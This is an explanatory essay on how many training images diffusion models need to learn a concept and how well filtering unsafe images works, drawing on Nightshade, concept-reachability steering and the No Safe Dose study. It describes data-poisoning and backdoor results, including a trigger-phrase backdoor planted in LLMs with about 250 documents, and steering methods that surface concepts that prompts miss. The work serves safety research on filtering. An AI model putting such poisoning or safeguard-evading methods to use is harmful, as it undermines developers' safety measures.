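A model can reproduce a particular photograph without having learned to draw its subject in new ways. According to Verma and colleagues, groups led by Gowthami Somepalli and Nicholas Carlini showed in 2023 that diffusion models can memorise duplicated training images. The Decoder reported that in Somepalli's tests of Stable Diffusion, about 2% of randomly generated pictures closely resembled an image in the dataset. The researchers suspected several causes, including that some training images were repeated more often than others.

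This can happen even to people well below every imitation threshold in the table, such as a private person whose one photograph appears on 100 websites. Removing duplicate images, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, addresses the problem more directly than counting images of the person.

Deliberately altered images can have a much larger effect than ordinary ones. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) developed *Nightshade* so that artists could deter companies from training on their work without permission. Fewer than 100 altered images could control what Stable Diffusion XL, a later and larger version, drew for a chosen prompt, and 50 could make it draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. A similar attack using ordinary pictures with false captions took 500 to 1,000 images.

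The result shows that some training images can have about ten times as much influence as others. Shan and colleagues explain that ordinary pictures of a concept differ so much in their captions, composition and visual features that their effects partly cancel out. The result doesn't show that a model can learn a new concept from 50 pictures, because the model had already learned what a cow looks like before it was trained on the altered images.

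"Nightshade: Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models" found that in LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns it examined each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the images. "Dog" appeared in about 0.1%. This rarity, which the paper calls concept sparsity, explains why a small number of images can change what a model has learned about a word.

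In absolute numbers, though, these concepts are not rare. A share of 0.04% is 240,000 images. Even "alien", the least frequent of the ten popular prompt words listed, appeared in 0.0087% of the captions, or about 52,000 images, which is more than 80 times the highest threshold in the table.

### Faces, styles and older models

Verma and colleagues measured thresholds for named people and artists, but not for nudity, violence, children or any other sensitive category. A face is a narrow concept that the model must distinguish from millions of similar faces, while nudity covers many kinds of pictures and shares many features with ordinary images of people. The threshold for a category like nudity could be much lower or much higher than 400.

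Their way of counting would not work for these categories either. They note that it fails for things so common that captions don't mention them, such as shoes or trees. Captions often leave out children too, as the tests by Creţu and colleagues showed.

The newest of the four models, Stable Diffusion 2.1, dates from December 2022, and the researchers do not claim that their figures apply to other models or datasets. No one appears to have published a replication on a model from 2025 or 2026. A replication would require access to the training data, which most developers keep private, although open collections such as MONET would make it possible.

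The machine-written captions that many developers now use could raise or lower the threshold. If they describe someone as "a man in a grey suit" without naming him, the generator has fewer chances to connect his name with his face, and the threshold for a named person may rise. If the captioning model recognises and describes a concept, better captions could let the generator learn it from fewer images.

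## The coloured-shapes experiment: whether a rare concept is unlearned or only hard to prompt

OpenAI checked GLIDE's people filter by prompting the finished model for people and looking at the pictures. Verma and colleagues also measured their thresholds by prompting, in their case for names. If a concept doesn't appear in such a test, the model may not have learned it, or may have learned it without reliably linking it to the words in the prompt. To tell these apart, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, 2025) trained small models on pictures of coloured shapes, where they controlled every image and could try more than one way of getting the model to produce a concept.

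### The shapes and the two methods

Each picture is 64 pixels square and shows two shapes of different colours on a black background, one partly covering the other. With three shapes (circle, triangle, square) and three colours (red, green, blue), there are 54 combinations. The caption names the combination, for example "a red triangle behind a green square". The full dataset has 1,000 pictures of each combination, or 54,000 in all. To make a concept rarer, the researchers replaced pictures that showed it with pictures of other combinations, keeping the total about the same. They trained only the denoising network, which has 3.7 million parameters, and used a ready-made, frozen text encoder, as most developers do.

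Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues define a combination's reachability as the fraction of a given method's pictures that contain it, so it can be high for one method and low for another. For each measurement they generated 100 pictures and averaged the results of four separately trained models. Small classifiers checked the pictures, and in a test they matched human labels 96.6% of the time.

In ordinary prompting, the user controls only the words. The denoising network processes the encoded prompt and the noisy picture layer by layer, and each layer produces numbers called activations. Steering changes some of these activations directly while the picture forms, without changing the model's parameters. The technique is common in language model research, and *SHIFT* (2026) applies it to the newer image generators built on transformers.

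Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues steered by adding a fixed list of numbers, v, in one of two places: to the text encoder's output, or to the activations at the narrowest layer in the middle of the network. To find v, they took pictures of the target combination, added noise to them as in training, and searched for the v that minimises

average of (noise − network's estimate, given the noisy picture, the prompt and v)²

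This is the ordinary training objective, except that the parameters stay frozen and only v changes. When v modifies the text encoding, it has 5,120 numbers. Optimizing v is in effect a search for an ideal prompt that need not correspond to any words.

### The fall below 1%

With the balanced dataset, both prompting and steering the text encoding reached their targets more than 90% of the time. Steering the middle layer worked less well when the target differed from the starting prompt in several respects.

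The researchers then chose one target, a red triangle behind a green square, and made one part of it rarer at a time, such as red shapes at the back or squares in front. Each of these concepts appears in a third of the balanced dataset. As the concept became rarer, reachability declined only slightly until about 1% of the pictures showed it, then fell steeply. The pattern was similar for all four parts of the target.

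Steering also became less reliable below 1%, but it declined less sharply than prompting, most clearly for squares in front. When no training picture had a square in front, prompting never produced the target, but steering the text encoding produced it more than half the time.

By my count of the remaining combinations, about 18,000 training pictures still had a square at the back, partly hidden by the shape in front. The model had to assemble a complete square from these and place it at the front. No shape was missing from every position, so the experiment doesn't show that steering can produce something a model has never seen. Even for shapes and colours missing from only one position, in some cases every method scored close to zero.

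In another test, the researchers removed every example of a single combination, such as a green triangle behind a blue square, and kept the other 53 combinations. Ordinary prompts still produced the missing combination reliably, because the model composed it from the others.

Composition was harder when two concepts always occurred together. In one dataset, every blue shape at the back was a circle, and every circle at the back was blue. Prompting could not separate the two concepts, but steering did so with moderate success. When the researchers added pictures of other blue shapes at the back, the model quickly learned to draw those and also tended to improve at circles in other colours. Images that a filter misses can likewise show a model that two features need not go together.

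Removing words from captions had a very different effect from removing pictures. When the captions did not mention a feature, such as the colour at the back, the model still drew it but chose its value roughly at random. Steering helped only a little. For models whose captions described fewer than two of the four features, average accuracy was below 30% with either method. Removing a sensitive word from captions may therefore stop users from requesting the concept without stopping the model from drawing it.

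### Faces with and without hats

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for photographs, using 16,000 faces from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits labelled for features such as hats. The balanced set had 4,000 pictures each of men with hats, men without hats, women with hats and women without hats. They then reduced the number of pictures with hats and tried to generate men wearing them. Reachability again dropped sharply at about 1%.

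For this test, the researchers fitted each steering vector to 100 pictures of the target. At 1%, the training set has only about 160 pictures of hats, of which about 80 show men if they removed both kinds evenly. Steering this model toward men in hats would therefore require more pictures of them than the model was trained on.

### One per cent as a count and as a share

The table compares the 1% mark with the imitation threshold for celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1. The conversions between counts and shares are our own.

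| Training set | Concept | Images in the set | Threshold as a count | Threshold as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | a colour or shape in one position | 54,000 | about 540 | about 1% |
| CelebA faces | a hat | 16,000 | about 160 | about 1% |
| LAION2B-en | a celebrity's face | 2.32 billion | 399 | 0.000017% |

The 1% threshold is not a general rule. If a model could show a concept only when it made up at least 1% of the training data, Stable Diffusion would need 23 million pictures of a celebrity, and it clearly doesn't. The three thresholds are within a factor of four of each other in number of images, but as a share of the training data, the 1% threshold is about 58,000 times the one for celebrities.

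The similar counts may be a coincidence, however. The researchers didn't vary the size of their dataset while looking for the drop, so they can't tell whether it depends on the number of images (540) or their share of the dataset (1%). With a million pictures of shapes, the drop might still come at about 540 images, or it might come at 10,000. The two small experiments are weak evidence that the share matters, because both thresholds were near 1% although one dataset was more than three times as large. But the experiments also differed in subject and length of training, and the researchers give the 1% mark only as an approximation.

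The number of passes through the training data also differs. The shapes models made 70 passes, so they used the 540 pictures about 38,000 times in total. The hat models made 400 passes and used their 160 pictures about 64,000 times in total. Large web models usually make far fewer passes. With three passes, a model would use 399 pictures of a celebrity about 1,200 times in total.

Longer training might lower the number of images needed to learn a concept, so part of the apparent threshold could come from stopping training too early. *Transformers Learn the Optimal DDPM Denoiser for Multi-Token GMMs* (2026) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which the training set kept all the pictures of 0, 1 and 3 but only 30% of those of 2. The quality of the generated 2s improved more slowly. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that a stopping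 time that suits one class can leave another insufficiently learned.

The shapes experiment is still better evidence of a sharp drop than the comparison of celebrities, because the researchers changed the prevalence of one concept and kept almost everything else the same. Its result is also closer to what Verma and colleagues found in the original training of Stable Diffusion than to the gradual slope in their fine-tuning experiment. A developer with billions of images cannot use it to determine how many images of a concept can safely remain after filtering.

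### Whether steering finds a concept or teaches it

A sceptic could say that steering adds the missing concept instead of finding it. The researchers fit v to pictures of the target, and its 5,120 numbers can hold a lot of information about a square. In that case, successful steering would be closer to light fine-tuning than to a test of what the model had learned.

The tests with incomplete captions are evidence that v cannot teach a model every concept. In those tests, the researchers also fitted v to pictures of the full target, and the training pictures had shown every colour and shape, yet steering mostly failed. The vector might still teach a model something easier, such as moving a known shape from the back to the front.

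An earlier experiment in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence, because the researchers steered the models without fitting anything to pictures of the target. They trained models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested whether they could draw small blue ones. Given the plain prompt, some models succeeded after about 8,000 training steps, while others still failed at the end of training. When the researchers strengthened the part of the model's input representation that stood for "blue", every model succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Asking for a more extreme blue than the training data contained worked from about the same point.

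Before that point, none of the methods worked. Park and colleagues conclude that a model acquires a capability quite suddenly and only later learns to connect it with the prompt. They found the same gap with photographs from CelebA when they left out women wearing hats. Changing the model's internal representations could produce a woman in a hat from roughly 500,000 training steps onwards, but prompts still could not after 2 million.

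In all these cases the model had seen each ingredient many times, and its hidden ability was to combine them. It is less clear that a model could have a hidden ability to draw an object it had seen only ten times.

### Drawing rare concepts out of finished models

Researchers have studied rare concepts for reasons unrelated to safety, since users want pictures of unusual things. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, asked Stable Diffusion for 100 pictures of each of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet and used a classifier to check them. For the rarest quarter of classes, only about half the pictures showed the right object. The classes that failed had fewer than 10,000 examples in the training data, but many of them still had thousands.

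Samuel and colleagues suspected that models fail to draw rare concepts because of the starting noise. During training, a common concept such as a dog appears with many noise patterns, so almost any random start can lead to a dog. A rare concept appears with few, so most random starts are unlike those it appeared with in training. Their method, SeedSelect, searches for a starting pattern that produces a picture resembling a few reference photographs, typically three to five. It leaves the model unchanged and takes one to four minutes per picture on a data-centre processor, or seconds with a shortcut. On ImageNet and two species-recognition datasets, one of them only of birds, its pictures were correct more often than those of every competing method.

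SeedSelect measures the resemblance partly with CLIP, so the search also draws on what CLIP has learned. OpenAI had seen the same complication with GLIDE, where CLIP guidance restored some of what OpenAI's filter had removed.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested their steering method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 200 reference pictures per concept. The word "beaker" occurs in about 52,000 LAION captions, 130 times the imitation threshold for celebrities, yet the model often failed to draw one when prompted. Steering visibly improved the beakers but helped much less with "a person walking left". The word "left" is the problem in that phrase, since "walking" occurs in more than 3.4 million captions but "walking left" in only 431. In some of the steered images, the person even turned to the right. The researchers show examples for these tests but give no success rates.

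Even common objects can be missing from a model's pictures. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared real photographs with pictures that four models generated from the same captions, using a network that breaks images down into 32,000 visual features. The models drew some things, including bird feeders and DVDs, far less often than they should have. *RAIGen* (2026) instead searches inside the model for features that rarely become active, and strengthens them to make rare attributes appear more often in pictures from two versions of Stable Diffusion.

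Several methods from 2026 need no reference photographs from the user. Most use RareBench, a set of 320 prompts for oddities such as a hairy octopus, and have a language model rate from 0 to 100 how well each picture fits. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, run the denoising network with both "a hairy octopus" and "an octopus" at every step, and add a multiple of the difference:

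new estimate = usual estimate + s × (estimate for "a hairy octopus" − estimate for "an octopus")

The difference isolates the effect of "hairy", and s sets how strongly to exaggerate it. If s is too large, the octopus becomes unrecognisable, so the method also constrains the picture to the outline of an ordinary octopus. The method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's average score across the eight RareBench categories from 79 to 88. Jiang and colleagues describe this as activating potential the model already had.

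*ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) begins generation by alternating the rare prompt, such as "a hairy frog", with a more common one, such as "a hairy animal", then switches to the rare prompt as the picture takes shape. With two other adjustments, this raised the average for Stable Diffusion 3 from 61.5 to 83.1.

Generating several pictures and keeping the best also helps. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion XL on the RareBench prompts with several objects. A single attempt scored 55.4 on average, and the best of eight scored 62.7. The paper's method, which scored 69.0, starts four pictures at once, previews how each will turn out, and repeatedly replaces the less promising ones with copies of the promising ones. It relies on an outside program to judge the previews, but the unaltered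 model generates every picture.

These results are mostly about rare combinations of common things. Ni, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *RADIANCE* that a model may draw dolphins and thorns well and still fail at a thorny dolphin, because the usual look of a dolphin overwhelms the thorns. Better methods can correct that imbalance, but they have not been shown to recover a single concept, such as one person's face, from the few hundred pictures that a filter might leave. Samuel and colleagues did study single concepts, though many of those had thousands of training examples.

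### Dataset size and crowded scenes

Evening out the training data should help a great deal if rarity alone decided what a model learns. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, using computer-rendered scenes of spheres and cubes. They trained models of about 90 million parameters on 2,000 to 100,000 images. In some datasets, every colour, position or number of objects was equally common. In others, some were much rarer, following the frequency of number words in LAION captions.

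The imbalance mattered less than the size of the dataset and the complexity of the scenes. With two objects, the models got colours and positions right more than 90% of the time even with unbalanced data. With up to ten objects in a scene, accuracy fell at a dataset size of 10,000. Counting was the hardest task, but became much easier when the objects sat on a regular grid. The weaker effect of imbalance is consistent with the drop at 1%, because a moderately uneven dataset may still leave every concept common enough to be learned.

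The counting results are hard to reconcile with any fixed threshold, though, whether it is set on a concept's share of the dataset or on its number of images. In the balanced datasets, each number from one to ten made up 10% of the images, whatever the dataset's size. With 200 images per number, the models were almost perfect, because they had memorised the training images. With 1,000 per number they did far worse, since there were too many images to memorise and too few to learn counting from. Their accuracy recovered with 10,000 per number.

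Jeong and colleagues also left out combinations, but many more than the shapes experiment did. They withheld between 10 and 80 of 100 pairings, such as a colour with a number. The more they withheld, the worse the models did on the missing pairings, especially for spatial relations. When asked for two everyday objects that had never appeared together in training, the models often drew only one. Removing one combination from a dataset may therefore achieve little, but removing many related ones can make a model considerably worse at combining concepts. More training data partly made up for the gaps, so the effect could be smaller in a model trained on billions of images.

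### What a failed prompt proves

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that companies that want their models to do more can give users new controls and "bypass costly retraining and dataset curation", since steering often succeeds where prompts fail. This is sensible advice for someone who wants a better picture of a beaker, although the researchers acknowledge that the reference pictures their method needs may be hard to get.

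For a developer who wants a concept to be absent, the same results suggest that data curation matters more, because a concept that prompts no longer produce may still be in the model. The fourth premise of the argument from rarity, that a failed prompt shows the concept was not learned, is false as a general rule. A learning threshold measured with prompts, including the imitation threshold, may only be the point at which prompts start to work, and the model may have learned something before then. A developer who filters to just below the threshold would then have a smaller margin than expected.

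How much this matters depends on whether users can steer the model. Users of a closed-weight model cannot change its activations, so what matters for them is mainly how it responds to prompts. They can still reword or repeat a request. If a model draws a concept once in 100 attempts, a tester who makes ten pictures will probably not see it, while a user who makes 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one. With an open-weight model, users can also steer or search for a better starting pattern. Some of these methods require pictures of the target, and a user with a few hundred of those could fine-tune the model instead.

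Filtering below the threshold still gives some protection against steering, which also became less reliable as the concepts grew rarer. A developer can use steering to test a filter more strictly than prompting does, at least for concepts whose pictures it may lawfully keep. If a model fails to draw a concept even with a steering vector fitted to good reference pictures, that is much stronger evidence that it hasn't learned the concept than a list of failed prompts, though a better method might still succeed.

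## Training one model on different shares of unsafe images

The coloured-shapes experiment left open whether the drop at about 1% depended on the share or the number of training pictures that showed a concept. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) varied both in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same text-to-image model separately on seven datasets that differed in size and in the amount of unsafe material, then measured how often each trained model produced unsafe pictures. The study appeared in May 2026, and a revision in November added several experiments and changed the explanation of one central result.

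### Seven datasets and one model

The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned images from three public collections, all generated by other AI models, mostly from the FLUX family. They sorted the images with LlavaGuard, a model that checks each one against a written safety policy covering nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters. LlavaGuard classified about 96,000 images, or 1.21%, as unsafe. The researchers then built the seven datasets by deleting unsafe images, repeating them, or drawing a smaller random sample.

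| Images in the dataset | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.21% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.21% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.21% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

The figures of 412,000 and 829,000 include repeats. No dataset contained more than 96,000 different unsafe images.

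The model was PRX, a design from the photo-editing company Photoroom, with 1.2 billion parameters and a frozen text encoder, T5-Gemma. Every training run had 100,000 steps of 256 images, so each model processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats, regardless of dataset size. Models processed each image about three times with the largest datasets, about 26 times with datasets of a million images, and 256 times with datasets of 100,000.

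Each trained model then generated one image for each of 10,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were ordinary requests and 9,000 were adversarial prompts meant to produce unsafe images, with 1,000 per category. Many of the adversarial prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image generators and their output, so they partly reflect what real users ask for.

LlavaGuard also graded the images the models generated. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) report in *LlavaGuard* that the program caught 91.4% of the unsafe images in their own test set and that 88.0% of the images it flagged were unsafe. Four of the five researchers who wrote *No Safe Dose* helped build it. Because LlavaGuard had also sorted the training images, a systematic mistake could affect both steps, so the researchers had three other programs grade the generated images: LlamaGuard-3, ShieldGemma 2 and the safety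 checker that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion. By all four programs' grades, the rate of unsafe images was lowest for the model trained on none, higher at 1.21% and higher still at 5%.

However, the judges' rates varied widely, from 9.2% to 19.3% for the model trained on no unsafe images. LlamaGuard-3's results are especially hard to interpret because it caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe images in the tests by Helff and colleagues, yet flagged 12.76% of the training images in the 2026 study, more than ten times as many as LlavaGuard. The differences between datasets are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

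An image counts as "unsafe" here if it breaks LlavaGuard's policy, even if it is lawful almost everywhere. Friedrich and colleagues did not train or test on illegal material such as CSAM. Felix Friedrich, the first author, works for Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models and supplied some of the computing power for the study.

### How unsafe output rises with the unsafe share

For models trained on about 8 million images, the rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training images to 20.6% when 1.21% of the images were unsafe, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. All of the increase came from the adversarial prompts. On ordinary prompts, every model's rate was between 0.5% and 1.5%, with no relation to the share of unsafe training images, and most of those unsafe ratings were probably errors by the judge.

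On the adversarial prompts alone, the rates were 18.3%, 22.8%, 28.2% and 29.2%. The researchers say that filtering removes about 35% of the adversarial risk, but they calculate this from the 5% dataset, to which they had added repeated unsafe images. Compared with the original collection, filtering lowered the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, a reduction of about a fifth.

A relation between the amount of a harmful substance and the size of its effect is called a dose-response curve. Friedrich and colleagues fitted one to their results:

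unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ), with n = 1.16

Here p is the unsafe share in per cent. The curve climbs quickly, reaches half its full effect at a share of 1.2% and levels off near 27%. If the model needed a minimum share to learn the concept, the output would stay flat at low shares and then jump. The researchers later added a dataset with a share of 0.6% and tested it on 4,000 of the prompts. Raising the share from zero to 0.6% added 2.7 percentage points to the output, and raising it from 0.6% to 1.21% added another 1.6. The curve is thus steepest at the lowest shares the researchers tested.

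If the curve holds at still lower shares, a filter can be useful without being nearly perfect. The best child detector that Creţu and colleagues tested had a recall of 93.9%. A filter for unsafe images with the same recall would reduce a share of 1.21% to about 0.07%. At that share, the curve predicts 0.4 points of extra unsafe output, compared with 5.3 points without a filter. The filter would therefore prevent more than 90% of the extra unsafe output, even with nearly 6,000 unsafe images left in a collection of 8 million. This is an extrapolation from a curve with four parameters, fitted to seven results at only four different shares.

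To measure how much chance affects these rates, the researchers trained five models on the clean dataset and five on the original one, each with a different random seed, and generated five batches of pictures with every model. The clean models' rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% and averaged 17.7%. The rates for models trained on the original dataset ranged from 20.6% to 22.9% and averaged 21.8%. The gap of about four points is therefore reliable, though a single run on clean data can miss the average by several points. The published table may also contain an error, because for both datasets the five results for the first training run are identical to the five for the first batch of pictures, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

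A model three times as large gave nearly the same rates, 16.3% on the clean data and 19.7% on the original.

### The same 96,000 images in a smaller collection

When the model was trained on a collection of 7.94 million images that included the 96,000 unsafe ones, 20.6% of its output was unsafe. This rose to 26.2% when the same unsafe images were part of a collection of 1 million. Since the number of unsafe images was the same in both collections, number alone does not explain the difference.

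When the share of unsafe images stayed at 1.21%, changing their number made little difference. The collection of 1 million images had only 12,100 unsafe ones, an eighth as many as the collection of 8 million, but the unsafe output of the model trained on it was 21.5%, compared with 20.6% for the larger collection, a difference within the range of chance. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that removing a given fraction of the unsafe images helps as much at 1 million images as at 8 million.

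The two datasets with a 9.6% share of unsafe images add little further support. Their models had almost the same rate, 26.4% and 26.2%, although one dataset had 829,000 unsafe images and the other had 96,000. But the 829,000 are repeats of the same 96,000 pictures, and each model was trained on each picture about 26 times on average.

The whole comparison fails to separate the share of unsafe images from the number of times a model processed one. Every model processed 25.6 million images in total, so it processed unsafe images about 310,000 times at a share of 1.21% and 2.5 million times at 9.6%. The results could depend on that number rather than on the share itself.

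To test whether unsafe output depends on the share of unsafe images or the number of encounters with them, the researchers trained a model on the 0.6% dataset for 200,000 steps instead of 100,000. This doubled its encounters with unsafe images to about 310,000, the same as for the 1.21% model after normal training. If the number of encounters determined unsafe output, the rate should have risen to the 1.21% model's 20.0%. Instead, it stayed within half a point of 18.4% throughout the extra training and ended at 18.8%. This favours the share as the explanation, but the result comes from a single training run, and the final gap of 1.2 points is not much larger than the sampling error of a test with 4,000 prompts.

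Experiments on language models had the opposite result. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models of every size tested, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The imitation threshold for celebrities' faces also looks more like a count than a share of the dataset, since 399 pictures are a tiny fraction of 2.3 billion.

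These findings might be consistent with each other if a concept's effect depends on its share of the training examples that match the prompt. The trigger phrase occurred only in the planted documents, so every example containing it taught the same behaviour, however much other text there was. Similarly, a celebrity's name occurs mostly in captions of pictures of that celebrity. But most of the words in a prompt for a nude or violent picture also occur in the captions of millions of harmless pictures, which would reduce the effect of the unsafe ones. No one has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, adding harmless images to a collection would do little to stop a model from learning to depict a named person, but could weaken its learning of a broad category such as nudity.

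The second premise of the argument from rarity, that the threshold is a number of images, is therefore doubtful for broad categories. But all of this evidence comes from collections of at most 8.6 million images, and commercial collections are hundreds of times larger.

### Unsafe pictures from a model trained on none

The model trained on no unsafe images still produced them for 16.6% of the prompts, a rate the researchers call the floor. This is more than three fifths of the highest rate in the study. The unsafe images came from many different prompts. When the researchers ran 256 of the test prompts 16 times each, 57% never produced an unsafe image, about 40% did on some attempts, and 2% did every time. A user who retries can therefore get unsafe images from many more prompts than the rate for single attempts suggests.

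The simplest explanation for the floor is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe images. The filtered dataset still contained 80,366 images that at least two of the three other judges flagged, nearly as many as LlavaGuard had removed. The researchers therefore trained a new model only on images that all four judges considered safe. This stricter filter discarded a further 14.7% of the images, mostly because of LlamaGuard-3, and the floor fell to 13.6%. With two smaller datasets of 769,000 images each, the floor was 13.8% under the strict filter and 15.3% under the normal one. Missed images may explain a small part of the floor, but these reductions are smaller than the differences between runs on identical data.

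LlavaGuard looks for violations of a policy, which allows many pictures that show sensitive things in an acceptable way. When Helff and colleagues used it on ImageNet, it assigned about 36,000 images to the category of weapons or substance abuse but judged only 11,000 of them unsafe. The clean dataset therefore probably includes many harmless pictures of rifles, and perhaps some medical nudity. This matters for the argument from rarity because a dataset with no unsafe images can still have far more than a few hundred images of a weapon.

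The generated training images might also have caused the floor, so the researchers trained a model on 1.49 million real web photographs that LlavaGuard classified as safe. The photographs came from MONET, the public dataset by Aubin and colleagues. The floor rose to 23.1%. A model may learn more about how bodies and injuries look from real photographs, but the two collections also differ in subjects and captions, so the cause is uncertain. In the sample of 1.5 million MONET photographs, MONET's own detectors for sexual images gave none a score above 0.5, while at least one of the four judges flagged 91,466, or 6.1%. Some of the difference arises because the judges' policies cover more than sexual images.

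The text encoder could also be a source of unsafe images, because its developers trained it on text that nobody had filtered for unsafe content. The researchers replaced T5-Gemma with CLIP and with a safer version of CLIP. The developers of the safer version had a language model write matching safe and unsafe sentences, generated images for them, and trained CLIP further so that unsafe words and images lost their usual connections (*Safe-CLIP*, 2023).

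| Text encoder | Clean data | Original data (1.21% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Changing the encoder helped more than filtering the images. Safe-CLIP with unfiltered data produced unsafe output less often than T5-Gemma with filtered data, and the two measures together reduced unsafe output from 20.6% to 9.6%. Some of the improvement comes from switching to CLIP. The safety training accounts for about five percentage points, the difference between CLIP and Safe-CLIP.

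In the first version of their study, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the floor to the text encoder's training. To test this, they calculated which direction in T5-Gemma's representations distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones, then removed it during image generation. This did not lower the unsafe rate, which was 15.6% before and 16.8% after. In the revised version, they instead attribute the floor mainly to the image model's ability to compose unsafe pictures from safe parts. They inferred this by ruling out alternatives and did not demonstrate the composition itself. The encoder may still contribute in a more complicated way than a single direction. Creţu and colleagues tested composition directly, using children wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in for abuse images.

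Whatever its cause, the floor is evidence against the fifth premise of the argument from rarity, that the model cannot compose the concept from others. The formula implies that a concept with no images in the dataset needs no filter, yet the model still generated unsafe images.

### After fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually fine-tune a model on attractive pictures before releasing it. Friedrich and colleagues did this to all seven models with Alchemist, a set of about 3,100 high-quality images that all four judges considered entirely safe. Unsafe output increased in every model. The clean model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, which is higher than the 20.6% rate of the model trained on the original data before fine-tuning. That model's rate rose to 26.6%, so the gap between the two shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3.

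That fine-tuning lasted 20,000 steps and used each picture about 1,600 times, which can ruin a model. When the researchers repeated it with Safe-CLIP on other hardware, the model produced artefacts that the judge misclassified as unsafe content. They switched to 1,000 steps and still found an increase of 8.7 points with T5-Gemma and 9.4 with Safe-CLIP, so excessive training alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The Safe-CLIP model remained about six points safer than the T5-Gemma model because the encoder stayed frozen during fine-tuning.

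Earlier research had found a similar effect in models whose makers suppressed nudity after training. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, fine-tuned such a model on Pokémon pictures, and the share of its output that a classifier labelled unsafe rose from 3.9% to 20.0% in one configuration. *SPQR* (2025) reports that many other safety methods also weaken under harmless fine-tuning. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, fine-tuning seemed to undo the suppression before teaching the new style. This can't explain the result for the clean model, which had no suppression to undo. The 2026 study suggests that the attractive pictures made the model more capable and realistic in general, and therefore better at unsafe pictures too.

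The same explanation may apply to a trend the researchers found in open-weight models released between 2022 and 2026, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to recent models such as FLUX.2 and Z-Image. Newer models tended to produce more unsafe pictures. Pictures of nudity stayed roughly as common while pictures of self-harm became more common, which would fit with developers filtering out sexual images and paying less attention to other categories. But the models differ in so many ways that the cause can't be determined from the trend.

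Part of the trend may come from how the tests work. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 50 crude prompts from the message board 4chan. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled or otherwise damaged pictures 80% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for five models that interpret language better. The classifier rated 99.4% of the damaged pictures safe, so a weak model can seem safe because it fails to draw what the prompt describes. Speed may also contribute. *Haste Makes Waste* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) found that models trained to draw in one to four steps are often less safe than the slower models they imitate, and the trend includes fast models such as FLUX.1 schnell.

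### Categories and quality

The effect of unsafe training images varied widely by category. Output of nudity and sexual content followed the unsafe share most closely. Weapons and substance abuse made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original collection, but unsafe output in that category was only 0.8 points higher with the dataset containing 9.6% unsafe images than with the clean one. The increase was 2.4 points for nudity, which made up 27.9% of the unsafe images, and 2.1 points for violence, which made up 14.3%. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent relation to the unsafe share.

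Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs training examples to learn what a naked body looks like, while hate or humiliation depends more on the situation, which the text encoder can supply. They recommend filtering most strictly for the visually specific categories. The harmless weapon pictures in the clean dataset could also explain the result for weapons, because a model that has already learned what a rifle looks like has little to learn from the unsafe pictures.

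Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. FID compares a large set of generated pictures with real ones, and a lower score means they are more alike. The clean model scored 28.1 and the model trained on the original data scored 27.9. Tests of how well pictures matched their prompts, and of how much people would probably like them, also showed no consistent loss.

This is less surprising given that the filter deleted only 1.2% of the images, whereas the child filter that Creţu and colleagues applied to a web collection deleted 27%. Such scores also average over thousands of everyday captions and could easily miss a narrow side effect, such as the disappearance of female chief executives that OpenAI found in 2022.

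### Down to a few hundred images

The experiment does not test the claim implied by the title *No Safe Dose*, that even the smallest number of unsafe images does harm. Among the datasets with about 8 million images, the lowest nonzero share was 0.6%, or 47,770 unsafe images. The smallest nonzero number in any dataset was about 1,200, in the collection of 100,000 images, spread across nine broad categories. By contrast, Verma and colleagues' imitation thresholds are a few hundred images of a single face or style.

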